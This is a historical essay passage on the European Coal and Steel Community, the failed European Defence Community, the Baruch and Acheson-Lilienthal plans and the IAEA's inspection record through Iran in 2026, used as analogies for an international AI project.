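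In 1954 the High Authority admitted that most firms were ignoring its rules on published prices. It tried to let firms deviate from their published prices by up to 2.5%, but French and Italian steelmakers objected and the Court struck the change down. Alter and Steinberg remark that only the High Authority was really held to the rules.

The Dutch coal association challenged a bonus that Germany had been paying its miners since 1956, and in 1961 the Community's Court of Justice ruled it an illegal subsidy. Germany repealed the bonus, though it took three years and a good deal of prodding. No ruling by the League of Nations or the UN Security Council had made a large state change its domestic spending in this way.

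### The coal glut of 1958 and 1959

By the late 1950s Europe had too much coal. Falling Atlantic freight rates had made American coal cheap, and oil was replacing coal in homes and factories. Unsold stocks at the pitheads rose from 7 million to 22 million tonnes in a year. Belgium, with its old and expensive mines, suffered most.

The High Authority asked the Council to declare a "manifest crisis" under Article 58, which would have let it set production quotas and restrict imports. According to Time's *Western Europe Old Habits*, the governments had little in common. Ludwig Erhard, Germany's economics minister, preferred tariffs on American coal and taxes on competing fuels. Italy wanted to keep buying American coal, and the French complained that cutting French output to help Belgium would mean "exporting unemployment into France".

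On 14 May 1959, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg voted for the High Authority's plan in the Council, and France, Germany and Italy voted against it, according to Laybourn's report from Strasbourg, *France, Germany and Italy categorically reject High Authority plan* (1959). CVCE's *The ECSC in difficulties* (1997) says that all six opposed it, but Laybourn's report is probably more reliable because it was written the day after the meeting. The plan would have passed by four votes to two if France or Germany had changed sides, but not if Italy had, because four votes were not enough without France or Germany.

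Jean-Marcel Jeanneney, the French minister chairing the Council, denied that it was taking away a power the treaty had granted. He said it had only declined to authorise a plan that was too interventionist, and that a supranational body should not limit what individual firms produced. But Article 58 provided for such limits, so he was objecting to the treaty France had signed eight years earlier as much as to the plan. General de Gaulle had since returned to power, and his government disliked supranational authority on principle.

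The ministers had an economic case against quotas. Most of them expected the market to recover. In fact the fall in demand was permanent, so quotas might only have kept hopeless mines open for longer. The same evening, the Council agreed to help Belgium, which had threatened to separate its coal market from the Community's if nothing was done. The help consisted of more money for miners on short time and permission for Belgium to subsidise its coal.

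Alter and Steinberg call the vote close to a death knell for the Community, but the High Authority continued to use its powers. In the autumn of 1963 it proposed a common commercial policy to deal with cheap steel imports. When governments could not agree on how far to protect their steelmakers, it issued binding recommendations that set a minimum tariff of 9%. France complained about the method.

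### The steel quotas of 1980

In 1980, twenty-one years after refusing compulsory quotas for coal, the Council approved them for steel. World demand had slumped after 1973, and a voluntary scheme to limit deliveries broke down in 1980 when some producers, mainly German and Italian, would not accept deeper cuts. The minister Norman Tebbit told the British Parliament that only Germany had opposed compulsory quotas and that it took three Council meetings to get its agreement, which came on 30 October 1980 (Hansard (1981)). Article 58 had originally required only a majority, but the ministers preferred to keep bargaining until everyone agreed.

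The quotas covered every firm that made more than 6,000 tonnes a quarter. The Commission set each quota by taking the firm's best output in the same months of the previous three years and reducing it. In the scheme's first quarter, it aimed to hold total production about 14% below the level of a year earlier.

By February 1983 the Commission had fined 18 firms, eleven of them Italian, for exceeding their production quotas, according to a list in Hansard (1983). The fines totalled about 45.6 million ECU, of which Klöckner, a German company, owed nearly three-quarters. Governments were harder to discipline. While the quotas were in force, France nationalised its steel industry to rescue it and Italy spent heavily on state-owned works.

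Alter and Steinberg give several reasons why governments changed their answer. By 1980 governments had spent six years and a lot of money on national rescues that had failed, and they agreed that capacity had to shrink for good. They were also glad to let officials in Brussels take the blame for closures. The United States was accusing European firms of dumping steel, which called for a joint response. Germany consented in return for a policy of phasing out state aid. Alter and Steinberg add that governments were less afraid of granting extraordinary powers temporarily because the treaty would expire. That seems the weakest reason, since the treaty still had more than twenty years to run.

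Governments therefore let the Community use its emergency powers only after trying almost everything else. The industry's slow decline gave them six years to try their own remedies, but governments might not have that long after an AI disaster.

### Why six governments agreed

France had the most urgent motive. Its steelworks depended on coking coal from the Ruhr, and by 1949 it was clear that the United States meant to restore German sovereignty and that controls like the Ruhr Authority would not last. A joint authority would keep German coal available to France after the occupation ended. Konrad Adenauer could exchange controls on Germany alone for rules that also applied to France, and Germany would have as many seats in the Assembly as France. Italy and Belgium insisted on five years of protection for their weaker industries.

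American pressure mattered at several points. The prospect of a free Germany forced France to come up with a policy of its own, and Monnet needed the help of the American occupation authorities to make German steel companies give up coal mines they owned. Britain stayed out of the negotiations because France required every participant to accept the principle of a binding authority in advance.

Scholars have disagreed ever since about what the bargain meant for the nation-state. The political scientist Ernst Haas, writing in 1958, expected integration to spread from sector to sector. Firms, unions and officials who benefited from the Community would look to it instead of to their own governments, and other industries would see its success and ask for the same. Technical cooperation would gradually lead to political union. The historian Alan Milward argued instead that integration rescued the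 nation-state. Governments after the war had promised their voters jobs and welfare, and in his view they gave powers to European institutions where that helped them keep those promises. One of his main examples was Belgium's mines, which depended on Community money for years.

The same six states founded the European Economic Community in 1957, which Haas could cite in his favor, but they made its executive weaker than the High Authority, with no power to punish a government that broke the rules. If loyalties had been shifting as he expected, the second treaty should have gone further than the first. The steel crisis was an even better test, because by then European industry associations were bargaining with the Commission. Yet when steel slumped again in the early 1990s, governments refused to repeat what had been done in the earlier crisis.

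Milward's account fits both votes under Article 58. In 1959 the large producers thought they could look after their own miners, but in 1980 they knew they could not do the same for their steelworkers. His account is less good at explaining why governments chose an independent executive and a court when an ordinary treaty would have been easier to control. The most likely reason is that France did not believe German promises about coal, and Germany did not want French officials to judge whether it had kept them.

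If Haas was right, a modest international AI laboratory might grow into an exclusive project, whereas Milward's account implies that it would stop growing as soon as its members thought they could do better alone.

### The European Defence Community

The same six governments tried to put their armies under a common authority, as they had done with coal. After North Korea attacked the South in June 1950, the United States wanted West German troops to help defend Europe. France feared a new German army, so in October its prime minister, René Pleven, proposed putting German soldiers into a European one. The six signed a treaty for a European Defence Community in Paris in May 1952.

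Members of the proposed European Defence Community would have merged most of their forces under a common budget and uniform. A nine-member Commissariat, modelled on the High Authority, would have run the army's administration, but ministers would have made the most important decisions, many of which required unanimity. France could have kept separate troops for its colonies. In wartime, NATO's commander in Europe, an American general, would have led the force.

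West Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg ratified the treaty, and Italy waited for France. On 30 August 1954 the French National Assembly voted 319 to 264 to drop the subject without debating the treaty. Communists and Gaullists voted together to reject it. Many other deputies disliked the idea of German soldiers in any uniform, or could not accept losing a separate French army a few months after its defeat in Indochina. Some of the fear behind the plan had also gone because Stalin was dead and the fighting in Korea had stopped.

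As a result, West Germany was in NATO within a year and entitled to its own army, subject to limits it accepted in return. This was the outcome France had set out to prevent.

France's refusal was not inevitable. It would have been reversed if 28 deputies had changed their minds, and four parliaments had voted for a supranational army, more than any other plan of the period achieved. But none of those four countries had much to lose. West Germany had no army, and the Benelux armies could not have defended their countries alone. Among the states that had ratified or were still deciding, only France had a large army, an empire and a permanent seat on the Security Council. An exclusive AI project would require the most from states in France's position.

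### The Community and the six powers

Private and state-owned companies continued to mine coal and make steel, and the High Authority regulated them. The treaty gave the Authority no exclusive right to do either.

The High Authority had no power over producers outside the Community. Cheap American coal was a major cause of the 1959 crisis, and the Authority needed the Council's approval to put quotas on those imports. An AI developer outside an international agreement could do far more harm than underselling its members.

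The Community had more power to bind a dissenting member than the League, the United Nations or the International Monetary Fund. The High Authority could overrule any government on prices or cartels, and either France or Germany could be outvoted in the Council. Inspection was also strong, because the treaty let officials enter a company's premises without further consent from its government.

Enforcement worked well against firms but poorly against states. The Authority could not fine a government that broke the treaty. It could stop payments to that government or let the other members retaliate, but only if two-thirds of the Council agreed.

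The treaty had a fifty-year term and no withdrawal clause. No member state left before it expired on schedule in July 2002, and governments that disliked a rule usually ignored it.

Three conditions made this easier than it would be for AI. First, the members were six neighbours who had chosen to take part, and Britain, the most reluctant candidate, had stayed out. Second, the two industries they shared control of were important but already losing ground to oil and to foreign competitors. Third, with American troops in Germany and an American guarantee against the Soviet Union, a French government could put its steel under a joint authority without relying on German good faith for its country's survival. The United States and China have no stronger power to give either of them that reassurance.

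## The refused plans for international ownership of atomic energy

In 1946, the United States proposed an international body that would itself own or run the dangerous parts of the atomic energy industry. The European Coal and Steel Community, whose treaty came five years later, only regulated mines and steelworks that others owned. The United States was then the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up once the new body controlled the world's uranium and the plants that could turn it into weapons. No government has come closer to offering an exclusive project.

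The offer followed from promises governments made within months of Hiroshima. In November 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada declared that there was no adequate defence against atomic weapons and that no country could keep a monopoly on them. The Soviet Union agreed in December to a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, which the General Assembly created on 24 January 1946. Its twelve members had to propose ways to remove atomic weapons from national arsenals and to protect states that followed the rules from states that broke them.

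### Why inspection was not enough

The State Department asked five consultants for a plan. They were David Lilienthal, chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency; the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the wartime bomb laboratory; and executives from Bell Telephone, Monsanto and General Electric. Their plan is known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report because Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, chaired the committee that supervised them.

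In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, the consultants Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) unanimously rejected the obvious idea they had started with, a treaty outlawing the bomb and inspectors to enforce it. Making fuel for power stations and making explosive for bombs involved the same mines and much the same plants, so inspectors would have to work out what the operators intended. Inspectors would also need to know as much as the operators about a quickly changing field, because they could not search for a factory that worked on a principle unknown to them.

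The number of inspectors needed was also discouraging. A single plant for enriching uranium by diffusion would need an estimated 300, who would have to question staff of every rank. Someone would have to keep track of scientists too, and probably students. The consultants doubted that able people would want such a job, and thought Americans would resent the inspectors as much as people elsewhere would. Worse, a government that suspected its rivals of cheating would have a strong reason to cheat first.

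The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed changing what counted as a violation. Only an international Atomic Development Authority would be allowed to mine uranium, so anyone else's mine would be illegal, whatever its owner meant to do with the ore. Inspectors would only have to find the mine. This could work because uranium was the only natural material that could sustain a chain reaction, and rich deposits were rare.

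The Authority would own or lease the world's useful uranium and thorium deposits and do the mining and refining. It would build and run the large reactors and enrichment plants. It would also have the sole right to do research on atomic explosives, so that the people looking for bombs would know at least as much about them as any government.

Countries and companies could do the rest under licence, including using radioactive tracers in medicine and running small research reactors and some power stations. These stations would burn "denatured" fuel, which contained an added isotope to make it useless for bombs. The Authority's own plants would still produce about half of all atomic power.

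Denaturing was the weakest part of the scheme. Barnard and colleagues acknowledged that a country with enough skill could remove the isotope added to denature the material. Within two weeks of publication, public doubts led General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project, to convene scientists to study the question, according to the State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). The technique never worked as the consultants had hoped. Without it, the Authority would presumably have had to run the licensed power stations as well.

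### Baruch's changes

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal, mainly because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants and changed their plan before he announced it on 14 June 1946. Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces his speech.

Baruch's main addition was punishment. The treaty would set penalties in advance for five offences, such as possessing a bomb, seizing one of the Authority's plants or obstructing its work. No permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator. He argued there would be no time for debate, because a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months.

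Baruch also weakened the Authority's ownership. The consultants had wanted it to do all the mining and refining, but Baruch spoke of "dominion" over uranium and thorium, with arrangements that would vary from one deposit to another. The Authority would interfere as little as possible with existing private and state businesses.

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) also lists the order of stages among Baruch's changes, because he wanted a survey of Soviet resources before the United States gave up anything comparable. This change seems smaller than the paper suggests, since the consultants had also made control of raw materials the Authority's first job and had left open when the United States would stop making bombs. Baruch did make the American commitment more conditional, by requiring the whole system to be working and the punishments to be in place before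 the United States stopped making bombs.

### Gromyko's reply

Five days later Andrei Gromyko proposed the reverse order. Under his draft convention, states would promise never to make or use atomic weapons and would destroy existing ones within three months of it taking effect. Each country would punish violations under its own laws. Two committees under the Security Council would deal with the exchange of scientific information and with compliance, and the veto would apply to both.

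| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium mines | Authority owns or leases them and does the mining | Authority has "dominion", with details to follow | Stay in national hands |
| Dangerous plants | Authority owns and runs them | Authority manages them and owns what they make | Stay in national hands |
| Punishment | Left for later | Penalties fixed by treaty | National laws |
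| Veto | Left for later | None for violators | Kept |
| American bombs | Given up at a late stage, on a date to be negotiated | Given up once control is fully working | Destroyed within three months |

Critics of the Soviet plan pointed out that earlier prohibitions had not stopped countries from holding large stocks of weapons. The Otago Daily Times' *SOVIET'S PROPOSAL* (1946) described the plan as a ban with no simultaneous inspection or sanctions unless the Security Council approved them, which seemed unlikely. The United States was the only country that had bombs to destroy.

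### Who gives up what, and when

Every version of international control needed a transition. The United States had bombs, plants and experience to give up, while the Soviet Union had a secret programme and territory closed to foreigners. The consultants expected control to start with raw materials, then extend to production plants and finally to explosives.

| Step | United States gives up | Soviet Union gives up | If the process stops here |
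|---|---|---|---|
| Talks at the UN | Some secret theory | Very little | The United States keeps its bombs and plants; a rival programme might save up to a year |
| Control of raw materials | Control of its uranium, and its knowledge of the subject | Control of its uranium, and secrecy about where it is | The United States keeps its bombs and plants, and has learned about Soviet uranium |
| Control of production plants | Its plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, and the know-how to run them | The right to build its own | The United States keeps its bombs; each country can seize whatever plants are on its soil |
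| Control of explosives | Its bombs and its weapons laboratory | The right to develop a bomb | Neither country has bombs, but each can seize plants and start again |

Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have made its biggest concession at the second step, and the United States would have made its main one at the fourth. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, complained that the Soviet Union had only "two cards" to play, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. He said Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue the game. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto. The Soviet newspaper *Pravda* asked why the United States could go on making bombs during most of the transition.

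The consultants had presented the same feature as a strength, assuring American readers that if the plan collapsed at any point in the transition, the United States would be in a "favorable position with regard to atomic weapons". Congress would hardly have accepted less, but the report was public, so Soviet officials could read this assurance too.

Gromyko's sequence moved the risk to the United States. If the process had stopped after three months, the United States would have had no bombs, although it could have used its plants to build more, and the Soviet Union would have given a promise that nobody could check.

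In December 1945 the State Department had written a softer draft that let governments start one stage before finishing the last. This might have narrowed the gap, but it could not make the concessions equal, because a country could resume making bombs but could not take back what it had revealed to foreigners about where its uranium was. The Americans had a milder version of this problem, since they could not take back the scientific theory they would have to disclose.

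Zaidi and Dafoe identify a deeper obstacle: any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them which Soviet sites to bomb. In 1949 the military writer George Eliot proposed just such an attack. He wanted the United States to give the Soviet Union an ultimatum to accept the Baruch Plan, and to attack its atomic plants with atomic bombs if it refused.

### From June to December 1946

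The talks made little progress over the summer, and in October the physicist Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, who advised the Soviet delegation, warned Moscow that it seemed to oppose any kind of verification. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's files, reports that on 28 October Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. The next day his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, attacked the Baruch Plan at the UN as a device for preserving the American monopoly. It also reports that in November Molotov suggested amending the Soviet proposal to include permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council's system, and that Stalin agreed.

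On paper, this was a real change in the Soviet position, but Baruch wanted a vote by the end of the year. Gromyko (1946), in *Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov*, sent Moscow the recommendations that Baruch had submitted on 5 December. They included a clause giving the UN commission the power to decide when one stage was complete and the next could begin. The United States could count on the support of most of the commission's members, so the Soviet Union would have had little influence over when the Americans had to give up their bombs.

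On 30 December the commission approved its report, including Baruch's recommendations, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. No country had a veto in the commission. But the plan could go no further without Soviet agreement, because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council and could in any case refuse to sign the treaty.

The Security Council asked for a second report in March 1947, and the Soviet Union submitted new proposals in June. OSTI's *international control*, a US Energy Department history, considers the Baruch Plan to have failed by then and describes the debate that continued into 1948 as token. According to the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a Soviet directive of November 1948 rejected quotas on atomic production unless they came with a ban on atomic weapons. The Soviet Union tested its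 first bomb in August 1949.

In January 1952 the General Assembly replaced the commission with a new one on disarmament in general. The following day the Soviet delegation proposed that international control and a ban on atomic weapons take effect at the same time, according to a government chronology published online by ICAAD. That would have removed part of the dispute over the order of steps, but by then both the United States and the Soviet Union had the bomb.

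### How firm the support was

Within a year of Hiroshima, official American policy included a version of a world monopoly of uranium mining, an idea that officials would have dismissed as naive in ordinary times. Zaidi and Dafoe find this striking and attribute it to fear of the bomb, the recent experience of war, the general enthusiasm for new institutions and the prestige of the atomic scientists. The episode is good evidence that a catastrophe can make radical proposals respectable.

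American support for international ownership was much weaker than it looked. Groves signed the letter that called the consultants' report "definitely hopeful", although he thought the United States should keep its bombs until war was abolished. James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, had set up the committee partly to stop Congress from taking over atomic policy. Baruch preferred no agreement to one that required further concessions. Some officials wanted negotiations mainly so that the public would blame the Soviet Union when the talks failed. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the American government had given up hope of agreement by the middle of 1946 and, like the Soviet Union, was negotiating for propaganda.

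Public support for international control was also weak. In polls from the autumn of 1945, about 70% of Americans did not want to share the secret of the bomb, though 90% thought other countries would soon have it anyway. In February 1946, a month before the consultants finished their report, news of Soviet spies made many people even more wary.

American officials were also too confident in their atomic monopoly. Groves usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb, but it took four. At the end of 1946 the United States had only about seven bombs, though one of its war plans from that January had called for 196. Officials might have valued the monopoly less if they had known how soon it would end and how few bombs the country had.

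### Could better diplomacy have succeeded?

The United States could have handled the plan better. Truman soon regretted appointing Baruch, who chose friends with little knowledge of the subject as his advisers. Secrecy kept officials from testing Groves's estimate against those of scientists who disagreed with him. Even so, Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the plan failed for several reasons, each sufficient on its own, so removing one or two of them would not have saved it.

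Their best evidence concerns Stalin, who ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, did not seem to fear an arms race, and opposed letting foreign inspectors into the country. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. But he also said Stalin knew Truman would not give up his, so the remark is not quite evidence of how Stalin would have responded to an offer he believed.

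Baruch's insistence on abolishing the Security Council veto was the clearest diplomatic mistake. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann all thought abolishing it was pointless, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war without a vote, and winning a vote would not help them if they were unwilling to fight. But Baruch had told the American public so often that abolishing the veto was vital that he could hardly back down.

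The critics were right about punishing a great power, but the veto could also have protected a smaller country with a powerful friend. Gromyko's June plan extended the veto to the control system, so a permanent member might have stopped an investigation before anyone had evidence of a violation. Baruch could have made a better offer by conceding the veto over punishment and insisting on inspections that no government could block. Stalin would probably have disliked those inspections more than the loss of the veto, though.

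A more skilful American team might therefore have obtained a weaker agreement, perhaps a ban with some inspection, but it is much harder to see how it could have obtained international ownership. The changes that Zaidi and Dafoe think might have been enough are drastic, such as Stalin dying in the autumn of 1945 or the Soviet Union being content to be the junior power.

They warn that this is one case, that a single large accident could have changed the outcome, and that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones. The documents from Stalin's files help only a little, because most date from the last three months of 1946, when neither government expected an agreement.

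The case still fits poorly with the view that a catastrophe will produce an exclusive project. The danger was public, and the United States offered to give up its monopoly on the bomb, but states transferred no sovereignty. Hiroshima had shown governments how dangerous the bomb was, but also how valuable it was to have one. Stalin concluded that he needed his own, although many scientists thought nobody should own one.

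### The plan and the six powers

As written, the Baruch Plan came closer to passing the six powers test than anything states have created by agreement. The Authority would have had the sole right to run dangerous plants and to study atomic explosives. Its right to mine was less certain after Baruch's changes, but nobody could have mined uranium outside its control.

Under the December text of the plan, the system would start only when every country whose participation was necessary had ratified the treaty. This would have prevented a great power from staying out while the others disarmed, but it also let the Soviet Union block the plan by not ratifying.

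A great power that broke the rules could not have vetoed its own punishment. But nobody had settled how the Authority would vote on ordinary business or who would supervise it. The consultants suggested that the Security Council might supervise it, which could have brought back the veto.

The Authority would have had strong inspection powers. Baruch wanted its staff to have free access, and surveyors could have returned to any region as knowledge improved. For suspicious sites outside their normal reach, the consultants had proposed a milder procedure. The Authority would present its evidence to an international court, which could then ask the government to open the site.

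Enforcement would have been weaker than Baruch's language suggested. The Authority would have had no army, and the consultants expected any UN guard at its plants to be little more than token. They relied instead on the Authority spreading its plants and stockpiles among several countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, the others could seize theirs and would not be far behind.

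Neither American plan included a right to withdraw, but spreading atomic plants across several countries would have given those countries the means to break the agreement and build weapons. MacAskill's proposal to divide an AI model's weights is meant to avoid this problem, although a government that seized a data centre would still have the computers to train a new model.

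## The IAEA: inspection by consent

Seven years after Baruch's speech, the United States made a much smaller proposal. On 8 December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower told the UN General Assembly that governments should contribute some of their uranium and other nuclear material to an international agency, which would store it and supply it for power stations, medicine and farming. He recommended the plan partly because it could begin without a worldwide system of inspection, which the Soviet Union had resisted in 1946. The IAEA, which opened in Vienna in 1957, was nearly the reverse of this plan, because it had the right to send inspectors but hardly any fuel to supply.

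### From fuel bank to inspectorate

Eisenhower meant his proposed bank of nuclear material to shrink the stocks available for bombs. The United States had far more material than the Soviet Union, and he noted in his diary that it could contribute two or three times as much as the Soviets and still improve its relative position. Molotov objected in 1954 that spreading reactors would spread the means of making bombs, because reactors produce plutonium. He was right, and his objection helped bring inspection back into the plan.

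The negotiators kept little of the plan for a bank of nuclear material. Under Article IX of the IAEA's Statute, members may offer whatever quantities "they deem advisable" and can keep the material in their own stores. The United States offered five tonnes of uranium-235, the Soviet Union 50 kilograms and Britain 20. Few countries drew on the offers, because they could buy reactors and fuel directly from a supplier. The agency finally opened a fuel bank in Kazakhstan in 2019, with 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, about enough to fill one large power reactor.

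The IAEA is a doubtful example of an institution founded after a crisis, because it was probably more a by-product of a long-standing danger than a response to a catastrophe. The plans that governments drew up in response to Hiroshima had failed by 1948. By the mid-1950s, many governments wanted nuclear power, American companies wanted to sell it, and American officials wanted the atom to be known for something besides bombs. The first objective in the agency's Statute is to "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity. But nobody would have sent international inspectors into power stations without the fear of nuclear weapons, which had grown since 1945.

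### What the Statute allows

Some of Article XII resembles the Baruch Plan. Under safeguards, the agency's system for checking that nuclear material does not go into weapons, inspectors have access "at all times to all places and data" and to anyone who works with the safeguarded materials or equipment. The agency can examine reactor designs, demand operating records and require states to deposit surplus plutonium with it.

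However, these rights apply only to projects the agency assists and arrangements where the parties have asked for safeguards. Article III limits the agency in the same way and obliges it to respect "the sovereign rights of States". A government can therefore join the agency, vote in it and receive its technical advice without letting inspectors into the country. During the drafting, India complained that controls would apply to poor countries that needed help but not to those that could manage without it.

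A Board of Governors from 35 member states runs the agency. Thirteen hold their seats as the most advanced in nuclear technology, worldwide or in their region, and the General Conference of all members elects the other 22. Each state on the Board has one vote, and none has a veto. The budget needs a two-thirds majority and most other decisions a simple majority. The Board can therefore outvote the United States, Russia or China, which the Security Council cannot do.

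The Board's decisions have limited effect, though. When inspectors report a breach, the Board must call on the state to correct it and must inform all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state does nothing, the Board can cut off the agency's assistance and ask for the return of materials supplied. The General Conference can suspend the state's membership rights by a two-thirds vote. These penalties would hardly affect a country that makes its own fuel, so serious pressure depends on the Security Council, where each permanent member has a veto.

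### How inspection grew

| Layer | Start | What it added | Whom or what it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facility agreements | 1959 | Checks on particular reactors, plants or fuel, usually imported | Anything else the state builds |
| Comprehensive agreements | 1972 | Checks on all nuclear material in peaceful use | The five recognised nuclear-weapon states and states outside the treaty |
| Special inspections of undeclared sites | 1992 | Visits to other places when a state's account does not add up | The same states; a government can also refuse and force a Board decision |
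| Additional Protocol | 1997 | Wider declarations and short-notice visits | States that decline it; the five accept it only in part |

Japan accepted the first safeguards in 1959, on three tonnes of uranium for a research reactor. The Soviet Union opposed inspection until about 1963 and then supported it. Under these early agreements, a state could open an imported reactor to inspectors and build another nearby without telling them.

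The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) closed that gap for most countries. The United States and the Soviet Union led the drafting, and the treaty opened for signature in July 1968. It recognises only five nuclear-weapon states, those that had exploded a device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and must accept safeguards on all nuclear material they use for peaceful purposes. In return they keep the right to develop nuclear energy, and every member promises to negotiate on disarmament "in good faith".

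The Non-Proliferation Treaty treats states unequally in inspection as well as in who may have nuclear weapons. No inspector verifies whether the five recognized nuclear powers are disarming. West Germany, Italy and Japan complained that inspection would expose their industrial secrets while American companies escaped it. President Lyndon Johnson responded in 1967 by offering to open American civilian plants to inspection. All five powers eventually made similar offers, but they choose which plants to list and exclude military ones, and the agency inspects only a few.

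India refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty and called it discriminatory. Pakistan and Israel also stayed out, and all three now have nuclear weapons. Nearly every other country accepted the terms. Most had no firm plan to build a bomb and gained a promise that their neighbours would not build one either. Many already had American or Soviet protection. The treaty had an initial term of 25 years. In 1995 its members extended it indefinitely, even though the five recognised nuclear powers still had their arsenals. This is one of the few cases in which states made a restriction permanent after the tension that produced it had eased.

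Under a comprehensive agreement, a government declares its nuclear material and inspectors audit the accounts, using cameras and seals. They aim to detect quickly if enough material for about one bomb is missing, which the agency puts at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. On routine visits, inspectors go to agreed points in declared facilities. The coerced inspections after 1991 revealed that Iraq had passed these visits for years while working on a bomb elsewhere.

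The Board responded in 1992 by confirming that the agency could request special inspections at places a state had not declared. It also asked for earlier notice of new plants. Governments now owe the design information as soon as they decide to build, instead of 180 days before nuclear material arrives. A state that accepts the Additional Protocol of 1997 must also declare its uranium mines, relevant research and factories for equipment such as centrifuges, which enrich uranium. Inspectors can visit such places on 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already on the site, and take samples that may show traces of undeclared work.

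More than 140 states have brought the Protocol into force, but states are free to refuse it, as Brazil and Egypt have long done. In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, ran nearly 1,400 cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

### North Korea, 1992 to 2003

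North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not bring a safeguards agreement into force until April 1992. It declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. Within months, the agency's laboratories found from samples that it had separated plutonium on several occasions, so it probably had more than it had declared. American satellite photographs showed two sites that seemed to contain waste from this work.

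The agency's head, Hans Blix, requested a special inspection of both sites in February 1993. North Korea refused, and in March it gave the three months' notice that the NPT requires for withdrawal. On 1 April the Board found it in breach and reported it to the Security Council. The Council only called on North Korea to reconsider, with China abstaining. North Korea suspended its withdrawal a day before the notice ran out, but still did not admit inspectors to the sites.

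In 1994 North Korea unloaded the fuel from its main reactor in a way that destroyed evidence of how much plutonium it had made, and left the IAEA. The United States considered bombing the reactor but negotiated a deal in October. North Korea froze its plutonium plants under inspection in exchange for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The freeze lasted eight years, longer than the intrusive inspections of Iraq.

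The deal collapsed after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. In December 2002 North Korea removed the agency's seals and cameras and expelled the inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the treaty the next day, arguing that only one day of its 1993 notice period remained. The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council again in February, but the Council did not impose broad sanctions until October 2006, after North Korea tested a bomb.

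The inspectors caught the false declaration within a year. After that, the outcome depended on governments, which were unwilling to risk a war and could not get China to support strong sanctions.

### Iran since June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, mainly because Iran had failed since 2019 to cooperate over nuclear material and activities at undeclared sites. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and on 22 June the United States bombed three nuclear facilities. *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), a report by the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, describes what followed.

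The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety by the end of June, and in July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. Grossi and the Iranian foreign minister agreed in Cairo in September on how inspections would resume, but Iran ended that agreement on 20 November, the day the Board adopted another resolution on Iran. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. Grossi reported in June that inspectors had visited only one of Iran's 22 declared facilities in the reporting period, the Bushehr nuclear power plant.

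The agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60% when the first attack began, and it had verified all but 8 kilograms. If all of it was at 60%, it contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, which after further enrichment would be enough for ten bombs by the agency's measure. A year later the agency could not say how large the stock was or where it was. Inspection had not stopped Iran from accumulating this uranium, but it had let the agency keep track of nearly all of it until the bombing and Iran's response ended that.

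On 10 June 2026, the IAEA's Board voted 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions, for a resolution stressing that Iran could not unilaterally suspend its safeguards agreement. The Statute also required the Board to report Iran's breach to the Security Council. The four Western sponsors of the next resolution acknowledged in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) that the Board had been delaying this report for a year to give Iran time.

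The Board finally reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September by 23 votes to 3, with eight abstentions, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). Russia, China and Niger voted against. Russia and China could not stop the report, but they can veto any action the Council might take on it. A similar report in 2006 led to several rounds of sanctions, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The permanent members were willing to act together then.

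Grossi's latest report, dated 13 November, concerned an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared the day before the first attack. Inspectors had planned to visit it on the day the bombing began. The agency still does not know the plant's "exact location" or whether it contains nuclear material (Reuters, 2026, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*). The following week, Grossi told the Board that inspectors had again visited only Bushehr in the last quarter (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*).

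Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that blaming Iran for the interruption reversed cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) by Press TV, the Iranian state broadcaster. He has a point about the bombed sites, because the agency itself had judged Iran too dangerous for its staff. But the strikes of June 2025 left 13 declared facilities undamaged, and by mid-2026 Iran was keeping inspectors out of all of them except the Bushehr reactors.

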